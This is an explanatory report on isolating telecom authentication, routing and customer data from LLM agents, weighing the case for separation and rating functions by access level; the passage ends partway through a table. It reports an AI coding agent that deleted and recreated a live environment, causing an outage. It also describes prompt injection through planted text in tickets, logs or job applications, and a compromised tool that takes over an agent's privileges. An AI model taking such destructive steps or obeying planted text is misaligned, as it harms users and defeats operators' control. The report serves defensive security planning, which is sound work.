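# Isolating authentication, routing and customer data from LLM-driven automation in networks

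## Networks, AI agents and the functions to be kept apart

A telecommunications network consists of equipment that carries traffic, software that steers the traffic, and software that engineers use to manage both. Operators have long automated parts of this management with scripts and fixed rules, and they are now giving some of it to LLM agents. In these programs, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are any functions or interfaces available to the agent, such as a database query or a command to a router. Cloud providers and online services are doing the same in their own systems.

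Failures do the most harm in authentication, which determines who may connect or log in; routing, which determines where traffic goes; and customer data storage, which holds what the operator knows about its customers. Isolating these functions means that an agent working elsewhere in the network cannot reach them, or can reach them only through ordinary software that checks every request.

### One web request, three planes

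Suppose a subscriber switches on a 5G phone and opens a web page. The phone sends a radio request to join the network to the nearest base station. A program in the operator's core network, the Access and Mobility Management Function, handles the request, and other core software checks the phone's identity against the subscriber database. The Session Management Function then sets up a data session and selects the equipment that will carry it. All of this happens before any of the web page is sent, in the control plane, the part of a network that controls where traffic goes and who may connect.

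The request then travels from the base station to a gateway, across the operator's routers, into another company's network and on to the web server. The forwarding plane carries this user traffic. Engineers often call it the data plane, a name that is easy to confuse with customer data. Each router reads the destination address on a packet, looks it up in a table that the control plane fills in, and sends the packet out of the matching port.

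The management plane consists of the systems and connections that operators use to configure and monitor the equipment. Delivering a web page doesn't involve it, but operators used it earlier to configure every device on the path, and one bad configuration sent through it can change how thousands of devices behave. A voice call follows much the same steps as a web page request, but it uses extra control-plane servers to ring the other phone and ends with a billing record.

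In practice the boundaries are less clear. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes a control plane that also does some management work and has many parts that accept instructions from outside software. A controller in the radio network runs third-party applications, the fastest of them in loops of under a second. Another controller computes the paths between sites from a map of the whole network, and an agent can send it routing requests through a programming interface. Core functions communicate over standard web protocols. Ameur and colleagues present these as places to connect agents, but someone who needs to keep agents out can use the same list to identify possible entry points.

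### Authentication, routing and customer data

Networks authenticate SIM cards, engineers and customers. The SIM check is the most important, and subscribers never see it. The subscriber database holds a secret key for every SIM card, and the SIM holds the same key. When a phone joins, the network sends a random number, the SIM computes a response from the number and the key, and the network compares the response with its own result. The key is never sent over the air. Anyone with a copy of it could impersonate the subscriber, and a program that overwrites the database entry cuts the subscriber off. Engineers also log in, usually through a central server that determines which commands each person may run on which device. Customers log in to accounts where they see bills, order a replacement SIM or move their number to another company. The procedure for a forgotten password is also part of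 authentication because it gives access to the account.

Routing between networks depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each one uses BGP to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, until routers everywhere have a way to reach each block. BGP itself does not check whether an announcement is true. A network that announces someone else's addresses, through a typing error or on purpose, can draw traffic meant for those addresses to itself.

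Operators therefore put route filters on their border routers. These are rules that set which announcements a router accepts from a neighbour and which it sends. If a provider's customer is a university with the address block 203.0.113.0/24 (256 addresses), the filter accepts that block from the university and discards everything else. Deleting the filter has no effect on most days, but it causes damage when the university's router announces a route it shouldn't.

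Customer data covers identity, billing, location and call records. Location and call records are by-products of running a network. The network has to track a phone's location to deliver calls to it, and it logs who called whom, when and for how long. This data therefore appears in the traces that engineers read when they investigate a fault, so an agent with access only to "technical" data may still see where customers have been.

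### How an LLM agent works

Unlike a conventional script, whose steps a programmer fixes in advance, an LLM agent uses a model to choose the steps as the work proceeds. The model only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program around it, which NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* calls the harness, keeps the session record and connects the model to its tools.

When a cell site that is dropping calls raises an alarm, for example, the harness sends the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the alarm and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a query for the site's alarms over the past hour. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the text and sends it all to the model again. The model may then request the site's recent configuration changes, and the harness appends that result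 too. This loop continues until the model returns a conclusion or the harness reaches a limit on steps. If one of the tools changes settings on the live site, the model can call it in the same way, and nothing in the loop itself distinguishes that call from a query.

Agents can also call other agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, outlines a chain that starts with a customer's trouble ticket. A supervising agent interprets the ticket and delegates to an agent for the radio network, which delegates to a sub-agent. The supervisor then brings in an agent for the core network, and if the radio and core agents report different causes, the supervisor resolves the conflict.

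### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

The model receives everything in the loop, including the operator's instructions, the log lines and the customer's description of the fault, as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). A programmer can label the parts, but the labels are tokens too. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'".

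Prompt injection takes advantage of this: someone places text in material an agent reads, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job application with a hidden line telling the screening system to approve the candidate. In a network, the text could be in a trouble ticket or a log message, since outsiders can often write part of either. If agents pass their findings along a chain, they may pass on the planted text too.

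The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but an LLM offers no such separation. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the countermeasures that researchers are trying, such as detecting suspicious text, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking for the model which part is data. The agency sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and it thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented. It recommends treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy".

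A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a print server that may read every file could print a confidential report for a user who isn't allowed to open it. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. Under this rule, an agent that diagnoses radio faults can read radio alarms but has no login to the billing system. Least privilege limits what a confused agent can do, but does not prevent the confusion.

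NGMN wants every agent to have a provable identity and a narrow role. Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the alliance's project, said in an interview for Fierce Network's *NGMN* that a trial with a single agent may not need all this, but a live network with several agents does. They could not say how many operators have put agent identities in place.

### What agents do in networks in late 2026

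AI agents in networks mostly read data and give advice. Pearce (2026) reported in November, in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, that operators use agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, while execution without people remains a longer-term ambition. In the research literature, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, that LLMs produce diagnoses, operating procedures and draft configuration changes, while separate controllers and authorisation systems determine what reaches the network.

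Ticket handling is among the most advanced uses of automation generally. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* surveyed 200 telecom executives in 2025. They reported the most progress in automatically resolving service tickets and repairing incidents, though only 30% had achieved this. One large Asia-Pacific operator told the institute that an AI diagnosis platform had raised the share of problems solved on the first call from 80% to 91%.

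Much of radio tuning involves no LLM. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* reports that T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but it does not attribute them to a language model. The faster radio control loops run in 10 milliseconds to a second. NGMN expects agents to reason more slowly than that and to call the existing radio applications as tools.

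The evidence on configuration and customer service comes largely from vendors. NVIDIA, which sells the underlying technology, lists applying configuration changes and answering customer-care questions among the jobs for short-lived agents. It also describes operators and partners piloting agents in customer care and anomaly detection. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan, Ericsson's June 2026 blueprint, in which agents would coordinate customer journeys, pricing and network changes from a single statement of intent. Such a layer would work close to both customer data and network configuration.

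TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* draws on a survey of 125 people at 80 companies. Almost a third had introduced generative AI into network operations, a category that includes simple text-drafting assistants. Most were still planning their use of both generative AI and agents. In *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, Daws (2026) reported that by September 2026 TM Forum, the industry's main association for this work, was urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as they moved AI into production.

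### The TM Forum autonomy levels

TM Forum also maintains the scale operators use to measure their automation. The scale is based on closed loops, in which a system measures the network, acts and measures again without human intervention.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every changing task |
| 1 | Assisted | Runs specific repetitive subtasks that people set up beforehand |
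| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs closed loops for particular units, under certain conditions, by fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Senses changes and adjusts itself in some domains, under policies that operators can reprogram |
| 4 | High autonomy | Decides across domains, using prediction and continuous learning |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Runs closed loops across all services and domains, including partners', for their whole life |

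According to TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks*, the main change for communications service providers (CSPs) comes at Level 4, where the system itself makes decisions that were previously made through processes people defined.

Surveys disagree about which level operators have reached. In the IBM Institute for Business Value survey, the average was 1.9, 6% of operators reported Level 4, and 22% expected to reach it within three years. TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of its respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. An Accenture study, which Fierce Network compares with TM Forum's report, put 79% at Level 0 or 1. Respondents largely grade themselves, and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. A typical operator is probably near Level 2, perhaps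 lower.

An average also hides differences between domains, because operators choose a level for each one. Orange runs its SD-WAN service (software-managed links between a business customer's sites) at Level 4, but its executive Roberto Kung told the IBM institute that "it doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere". TM Forum's leadership says Asian operators are leading, according to *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (Poulos, 2026).

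The scale has a more basic limit for isolation because it grades how much a network does without people, whatever the technology, so a Level 3 domain may contain no LLM. Zhang and colleagues argue that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether a system deserves trust to change the network. They treat how control is delegated as a separate matter, distinguishing between output that is advice, output that needs approval, and output that takes effect automatically within a set scope.

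### Four levels of access

Access levels set how much is delegated to an AI agent for each function, covering both what the agent may read and what it may change. An enforcement point, which is ordinary non-LLM software, applies these levels by allowing or refusing each request regardless of the model's output.

| Access level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing: it has no credential, tool or network path that leads to the function | Secret keys in the subscriber database |
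| Filtered reading | Read selected information after an enforcement point has removed the rest | Fault records without names or phone numbers |
| Proposal only | Also draft a change in a form that others can check, with no effect until something else applies it | A new route filter, as a draft |
| Limited execution | Also apply certain changes itself, from a fixed list and within limits that an enforcement point checks | Antenna tilt, within a set range |

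At the proposal-only grade, a person or a separate program holds commit authority, the power to approve a proposal for the live system. Each grade applies to one agent's access to one function. A radio-tuning agent, for example, might have limited execution over antenna tilt, filtered reading of fault records and no access to subscriber keys. An operator could run its radio network at TM Forum's Level 4 with those grades in place.

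## Whether to separate at all: the arguments and the objections

The case for keeping LLM agents away from authentication, routing and customer data has five steps:

1. When these functions fail, they fail for everyone who depends on them at once.
2. Testing alone cannot establish what an agent will and won't do.
3. Outsiders can write some of the text an agent reads.
4. An agent acts faster than people can intervene.
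5. So something outside the model has to limit what the agent can do.

Much of this reasoning appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that six national cyber agencies issued in May 2026. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general, so each step of the reasoning needs checking against the functions of a network.

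### Checking the five steps

The first step holds for shared components. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage of 12 November 2026 began in a set of email gateway servers and hit 74 countries. Press reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) describe hospitals, police departments and schools looking for ways to work without the service, and system administrators who could not open their management dashboards. The failure of a subscriber database or a central login server can also affect many users at once, but a wrong entry for one subscriber cuts off only that subscriber. A leak of customer data may interrupt nothing, but no repair can undo it, so for customer data the argument rests more on irreversibility than on scale.

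The agencies give several reasons to doubt testing. An agent may act differently on identical prompts, because models have a random element and the surrounding context varies. It may also combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and behave differently during an evaluation. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they reproduce only part of real working conditions.

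Another reason to separate these systems is that testing cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a harmful action. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean runs are still compatible with one failure in every 1,000. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 changes a day could cause harm every five days on average. Even this bound assumes that live inputs resemble the test inputs, which stops being true once someone chooses inputs to make the agent fail.

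Tests miss defects in ordinary software too, and the Microsoft defect lay dormant from July to November. But engineers who find a defect in conventional code can usually reproduce it, correct it and confirm that the correction works. A better instruction to a model makes a bad action less likely but does not rule it out, and researchers have measured nonzero rates of agents exceeding their limits. The second step of the argument therefore holds, although models differ from conventional software only in degree.

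How far the third step applies depends on the agent. An agent that reads trouble tickets takes in outsiders' text all day. Outsiders have almost no way to insert text into the input of an agent that reads only numeric counters from the operator's own equipment, unless that agent also receives the first one's summaries. The agencies warn that a tool can also send instructions back to the model. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and gains the agent's excessive privileges, including the power to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

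The fourth step needs rewording. The agencies say that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, but agents are slow by network standards. One person could follow a single agent step by step, though nobody could follow several hundred. Speed matters most when a single call does the damage, as a deletion does, because even an alert person would notice too late to stop it.

If the second and third steps hold, instructions to the model cannot supply the missing guarantee, because the model receives them as more text. The limit has to be enforced outside the model. The agencies accordingly recommend constraints that agents cannot override and a fresh authorisation check on each request. They also suggest a second agent to validate new tasks against policy. This may catch errors, but if the second agent is also an LLM, it has the same weaknesses as the first and cannot serve as the outside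 limit.

Any of the four access levels can have an enforcement point, so the argument alone doesn't show that an agent should have no access to a function.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption, in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent's solution was to delete the environment (the resources and settings on which the service ran) and create it again, according to the summary of the report in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

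A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper of two outages in recent months that involved errors by AI tools. In both, engineers had let the AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted by The Stack.

Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the December event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Citing other Amazon statements, The Decoder adds that the region was one of two in mainland China and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that it had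 seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with such tools.

In its post, Amazon gives no duration and does not mention the deletion. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so something may have happened internally. Outsiders cannot settle these points because AWS has not released its internal report.

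The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. The newspaper reported that an agent chose a destructive step and nobody reviewed it, while Amazon said that a role (a named set of permissions) allowed more than it should have. The outage required both failures, because an enforcement point would have refused the deletion without the permission, and a second person reviewing the deletion could have stopped it.

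Amazon's remedy addresses the complaint in the Financial Times by making peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. So the remedy is much the same wherever the blame lies: narrower permissions and a check by someone other than the agent.

Amazon's defence is also a general argument against treating agents as a special case. If any tool or manual action could have had the same result, the problem is access control, and a company that gets access control right needs no separate policy for AI. This is largely correct as guidance on what to fix. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks.

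It is less convincing about what correct access control would be. A company gives an experienced engineer a broad role partly because it trusts the engineer to leave most of the permissions unused. The company has much less reason to expect that restraint from an agent working under the same role, so a role that was acceptably broad for the engineer may be too broad for the agent. It is unclear whether agents make more mistakes per change than engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but gave no figures.

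The incident is weak evidence of how much harm agents do, because it involved a spending dashboard in one region, which is very different from a subscriber database. It is more useful as an example of how an agent with too much authority can turn a repair into an outage.

### Outages caused by people and ordinary automation

A far larger AWS outage in October 2025 involved no LLM agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The software maintained the records that translate the name of an AWS database service, DynamoDB, into network addresses. One of two copies of an updating program ran late and overwrote a newer set of records with an old one, which a clean-up process then deleted. That left the database's address in the Northern Virginia region blank, so programs that looked it up got no answer.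 The automation could not repair the error, and engineers corrected the record by hand. Knock-on failures in other AWS services continued for much of the day.

A rule against publishing an empty record would have helped here, whether the change came from a script, an engineer or an agent. Narrower permissions would not have helped, since updating those records was the program's job.

Thirteen months later, there was a cluster of failures that many people did attribute to AI. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) listed nine between 12 and 17 November 2026. The table adds findings that appeared in the days after the list.

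| Organisation, November 2026 | Cause made public | Reported connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12th | Dormant Windows defect exposed by maintenance, shifted traffic and peak load | Microsoft denied any |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13th | Saturated telecoms network; a new router is the suspected trigger | None |
| Workday, 13th | Disaster-recovery services wrote to live databases | None |
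| Anthropic, 13th | None found | None |
| United Airlines, 16th | None found | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16th | Software bug in on-premise hardware systems | Disputed link to patches for flaws that AI found |
| National Security Agency, 17th | Patch for the programming language PHP | Unknown whether AI found the flaw |
| Apple, 17th | Internal update | None |
| Marriott, 17th | None found | None |

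None of the nine has been traced to an AI agent, though for Anthropic, United and Marriott too little is public to rule one out. Microsoft explicitly ruled one out. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes the company's statement that the failure was "not related to cyber or AI / agents".

Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, took the opposite view, telling Fox News that superintelligence was behind the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). None of the causes in the table supports this claim.

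There is better evidence for an indirect connection. AI models now find software flaws much faster than before, and technical teams are hurrying to install the patches. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that botched patches had contributed to the banking outages and to the one at the National Security Agency (NSA). Hochstein found explicit reporting of patching work only for the NSA, but *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know whether AI or a person had found the flaw. If the link is real, AI found the flaws, and people or conventional tools installed the patches.

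These cases support a serious objection to isolating LLM agents. The largest failures on record come from upgrades, patches and scripts, so an operator that focuses on isolation may be guarding against a minor cause while the major ones continue.

One reply to this objection is that agents have had little opportunity to cause such failures. Most agents in networks still only read and advise, so we would expect few agent-caused outages whether or not agents are safe with more authority. Another is that a good enforcement point checks the request as well as the requester. Workday's recovery environment should never have been able to write to live databases, and a barrier against that would have stopped any program in that environment from doing so. The objection does show that isolating agents will not make a network reliable, and paying for isolation by cutting ordinary change testing could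 leave the network worse off.

### Slow repairs, lost benefits and tired engineers

Separation can also prolong an outage. If an agent could find and correct a fault in the authentication system within minutes, waiting longer for an approver would leave phones unable to connect, including some being used to call an ambulance. A policy based only on the harm agents might cause leaves out the harm from this delay.

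How much time an agent would save in an outage depends on what causes the delay. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that some Microsoft users had problems for more than 24 hours. Microsoft explained that it had restored services gradually and checked their stability at each stage, which took longer but reduced the risk of a relapse. A faster operator would not have removed that delay. Automation had also already played a part in the failure. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the service automatically redistributed traffic from servers that had become unresponsive.

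An agent with filtered read access can still speed up diagnosis and have a draft repair ready when the approver arrives. For urgent faults, an operator can approve a few reversible actions in advance, such as restarting a failed component. Separation still slows the repair of unfamiliar faults for which there is no pre-approved action, and the operator has to accept that delay to avoid a rushed, wrong repair.

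The same objection arises in patching, where the slow pace of human deployment could be a reason to let agents deploy fixes themselves. Forlini reports that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by one Anthropic model. Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while testing and deployment remain at human speed. But Amit Shah of InstaLILY AI, another executive Forlini interviewed, said the problem is that the AI may not know what else a repair will break, and that the person approving it sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. If he is right, agents would help most by testing patches on copies of those systems and reporting what broke, which doesn't require commit authority.

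For now, separation probably preserves most of what agents are good for. The improvement in first-call resolution that an Asia-Pacific operator reported to IBM came from a diagnosis platform, and diagnosis mainly needs read access. More is lost in customer service, where a customer who can't log in wants the account restored and has little use for a proposed fix. That loss will grow as agents improve. The six agencies openly accept this trade-off. They advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to consider whether simpler automation would do the job at lower risk, or whether to drop a low-value process altogether.

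The most appealing objection to separation is that an agent may be safer than the engineer it would replace. A tired engineer with administrator rights on every router may skip a checklist or type a command into the wrong window. An agent doesn't tire, and an operator can limit its permissions to one task on one device, which few companies do for their staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are so many fixes that staff are under pressure to apply them without time to test every one.

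But much of the safety in this comparison comes from the agent's narrow permissions, which would also make the tired engineer safer. Confining an agent to one task on one device is an outside limit, so anyone who recommends it has accepted the fifth step of the argument. The agent still has two disadvantages. An operator may run copies of one model across thousands of devices, so a weakness in that model can produce the same mistake in many places, whereas two tired engineers seldom make the same mistake on the same night. And although a fraudster can deceive an engineer, a stray sentence in a log file is unlikely to redirect an engineer, while it could redirect an agent.

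### What the six agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* lists the same co-authors. The guidance is advisory.

In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should never give agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and should use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under any ordinary reading, that rules out most work on subscriber authentication, routing between networks and customer records. The agencies also want mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

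The detailed recommendations are more permissive. An agent may not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, which implies that it may do so with approval. Examples include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies ask for credentials for privileged actions to be issued only when needed, and they want several agents and a person to approve high-stakes actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Organisations should extend an agent's autonomy in stages and withdraw it after failures.

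The two parts are consistent if the introduction sets the default and the details govern exceptions. A vendor could quote the details to justify an agent in a subscriber database, and a regulator could quote the introduction to forbid it. Someone judging a deployment should ask which exception the operator is relying on and who approved it. The agencies leave each organisation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

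### Exclusion, proposals only and execution within limits

Three positions follow from these arguments. Few organisations describe their position in exactly these terms, so the table groups them by what they have recommended, planned or done.

| Position | Who is closest to it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion: agents stay out of critical functions | The six agencies, as a starting point | Help with diagnosis inside those functions |
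| Proposals only: agents draft, and something else commits | Most operators in current practice; the arrangement Zhang and colleagues describe | Speed, and the approvers' time |
| Execution within limits: agents apply some changes under outside checks | TM Forum, in its call for limited authority and verified actions; Ericsson, in its June 2026 blueprint | Some protection against errors that the limits fail to anticipate |

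Amazon's position is hard to classify. It defends using AI tools on live systems but requires peer review for production access. That requirement brings it closer to the middle position if reviewers examine each change, but much less so if they only grant access.

The Kiro case doesn't favor any of the three approaches, because each would have prevented the deletion if properly enforced. Exclusion would have kept the agent out of the environment. A proposals-only rule would have turned the deletion into a draft for someone to reject, and execution within limits would have blocked it because it would not have been on the list of permitted actions.

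The positions differ in what they let an agent read. An agent that can only propose changes may still read customer records while drafting them, and if planted text redirects it, those records can leak without any change to the live system. Restricting who can commit changes does not prevent this. The important choice for customer data is therefore whether an agent can read it at all, while for routing it is whether an agent can execute changes or only propose them, since a bad route does harm only once a router applies it.

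An operator need not choose one position for the whole network, because it sets access levels function by function. The argument for imposing a limit from outside the agent applies to authentication, routing and customer data. How strict the limit should be depends on how many people a mistake would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how much text from outsiders the agent reads.

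## Choosing which functions to isolate and how strictly

To set access levels function by function, an operator needs a list of its functions and a consistent way to rate them. The work has five steps:

1. List the functions, including those that other functions depend on.
2. Rate each one on the harm a mistake could do and on what the agent would read.
3. Assign an access level to each agent that has a job to do there. An agent with no such job gets no access, whatever the rating.
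4. Record the level, the reason and the person responsible.
5. Set a date for the next review.

UK telecoms law is a useful standard here because it defines critical functions and already requires most of the paperwork. A network provider must identify the security risks to each function or type of function, write them down at least once every 12 months and keep the record for three years.

### Critical functions in UK law

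The UK rules have three layers. The Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, imposes general security duties, and regulations made in 2022 add specific requirements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) gives technical guidance to providers with a relevant turnover of £50 million or more. A provider may meet its duties without following the Code, but the regulator, Ofcom, can ask it to explain why, and courts must take the Code into account.

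The regulations define a security critical function as any function "whose operation is likely to have a material impact" on the proper working of the whole network or service, or a material part of it. A function can meet this definition even if its purpose isn't security. A provider that leaves a function off its list of security critical functions should be able to show, for example with a risk assessment, that it has no such impact.

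"Network oversight function" is the Code's term for components that "oversee and control" security critical functions. Examples include the systems that manage network equipment, the main login services, the firewalls between security zones, and audit and monitoring systems. An oversight function should normally count as security critical too, but many security critical functions are not oversight functions. The department tells providers to assume that skilled attackers are targeting their oversight functions and may have gone unnoticed.

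Once a function is labelled security critical, one authorised person must propose any significant or manual change to it, and another must approve the change. The same regulation requires providers to make changes through automated functions where possible. These duties are compatible if software applies what people have approved. The regulation does not mention drafts from an AI agent, so a cautious operator would have an authorised person adopt the draft as their own proposal before a second person reviews it.

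### What changed in 2026

The change log for the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the legal definition of a security critical function is unchanged, but the revised Code adds examples. Automation is now "likely" to be both a security critical function and a network oversight function, because it normally controls other critical functions. Functions that affect encryption are also likely to be security critical, as are small cells (low-power base stations) whose failure would noticeably reduce capacity or coverage.

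Some companies feared that this would cover harmless tools. The UK government's response to the consultation, *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), narrowed the wording to tools that can affect the entire network or a material part of it. Under that wording, an LLM agent that can change the settings of a whole region is probably itself a security critical function and belongs on the operator's list, while an agent that only summarises tickets probably isn't.

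The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favours automation in general because it reduces human error and speeds up repairs. But providers must now consider which activities suit it, and each automated process needs a named owner. Providers should check that the data behind decisions comes from a trusted source, that outputs are as expected, and that staff can easily roll back a failed change or return to manual working.

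An LLM agent fits this guidance poorly because trouble tickets are not a trusted source of data and the agent's responses vary too much for the "reproducible and comprehensible" operation the department wants. An agent's proposal can meet that standard if conventional software checks and applies it, even if nobody could reproduce the reasoning behind it.

The paragraphs on automation refer readers to the NCSC's principles for securing machine learning, which the department considers equally applicable to automation. They contain no separate rule for LLM agents. The government's consultation response mentions AI mainly as a source of operational benefits and as a tool attackers can use to find weaknesses.

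New guidance also covers application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs send each other requests. Because the Code counts API use as access to the network, an agent's tool calls fall under the access rules. Providers must limit each API to the data its job requires, restrict it by role, check requests against a specification and document the API in a central repository. That repository is a good starting point for listing what an agent could reach.

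The UK government issued the final version of the revised Code on 14 July 2026, and it is now in force. Providers have until December 2028 to implement the new measure on automation and until December 2029 to implement the one on APIs. An operator can therefore be on schedule while its agents still use pipelines and APIs that don't meet the new measures.

### The NICC criteria

Neither the regulations nor the Code defines "material". NICC, a UK telecoms standards body, tried to clarify the term in ND1448, *Guidance to Providers on interpretation of the terms PECN and PECS* (2024), where PECN and PECS stand for public electronic communications networks and services. However, the NCSC states in the document that it believes the interpretations are "incorrect", and Ofcom does not endorse them. NICC also wrote the guidance for the 2022 Code. Its questions are useful for finding candidate functions,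 but not for justifying a decision to leave one out.

For security critical functions, NICC suggests asking:

- If the operator lost sight of this component, would a security compromise be a likely reason?
- If the component malfunctioned badly, would the network carry on without adverse effects?
- Could the operator say it was meaningfully providing the service without it?

A component is probably an oversight function if the operator needs it to understand or recover the network, or if a user could use it to degrade the service or breach its security. NICC also describes "lower order elements", such as individual base stations. One such element may not matter much to the network, but a system that manages thousands of them does.

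These tests concern the network's operation, so they can miss customer data. NICC suggests that billing might fall outside the rules, since a network can technically run without it. The government dropped an explicit reference to business support systems from the Code's scope after companies objected, though it warned that some of these systems could still be covered. Other parts of the Code protect customer data, but an operator that isolated only its security critical functions could leave that data exposed.

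### Four rating questions

Four questions cover both kinds of harm:

- How many users would a failure reach?
- Can the operator reverse a mistake, and how fast?
- Would access expose secrets or personal data?
- Can outsiders write any of what the agent reads?

These questions overlap with the factors in the UK regulations, which are whether a function holds sensitive data, whether it is security critical, where its equipment is located, and how exposed it is to incoming signals. A UK operator would need to add a question about location. The question about outsiders' text is specific to LLM agents, and its answer depends on the agent as well as the function.

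One simple way to turn the answers into an access level is to let each answer set a ceiling:

- **No access** if the function would expose secrets, such as keys or passwords.
- **Filtered reading** if it holds personal data.
- **Proposal only** if a failure would reach beyond a local area, if a mistake might take more than an hour to reverse, or if outsiders can write some of the input.
- **Limited execution** if none of these applies.

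The agent's access level is the lowest of the four ceilings, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 3 (limited execution). Averaging the ceilings would be dangerous. Authentication keys, for example, have a ceiling of 2 for reach, 2 for reversal, 0 for secrets and 3 for outsiders' text. The minimum is 0, so the agent gets no access. The average is 1.75, which rounds to 2 (proposal only) and would let the agent read the keys.

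The one-hour threshold and the meaning of "local" are matters of judgement. An operator should fix both before it starts rating, or people will be tempted to adjust them to suit an agent they already want to deploy.

### Ten functions of a mobile operator

The table illustrates this method with an imaginary mobile operator. A real network's ratings could differ on any row. The table also introduces two new functions: the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and lawful interception, which copies a named person's communications to the authorities under a legal order.

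| Function | Users a failure reaches | Time to reverse | Secrets or personal data | Outsiders' text | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber database | All | Hours | Personal data | No | Filtered reading (totals and error counts) |
| Authentication keys | All | Months, if SIMs need replacing | Secrets | No | No access |
| Equipment logins | All | Hours or days | Secrets | No | No access |
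| BGP policy | All, and other networks | Minutes to hours | None | Some, in neighbours' registry entries | Proposal only |
| DNS | All | Up to a day, as other systems keep old answers | None | Some, in query logs | Proposal only |
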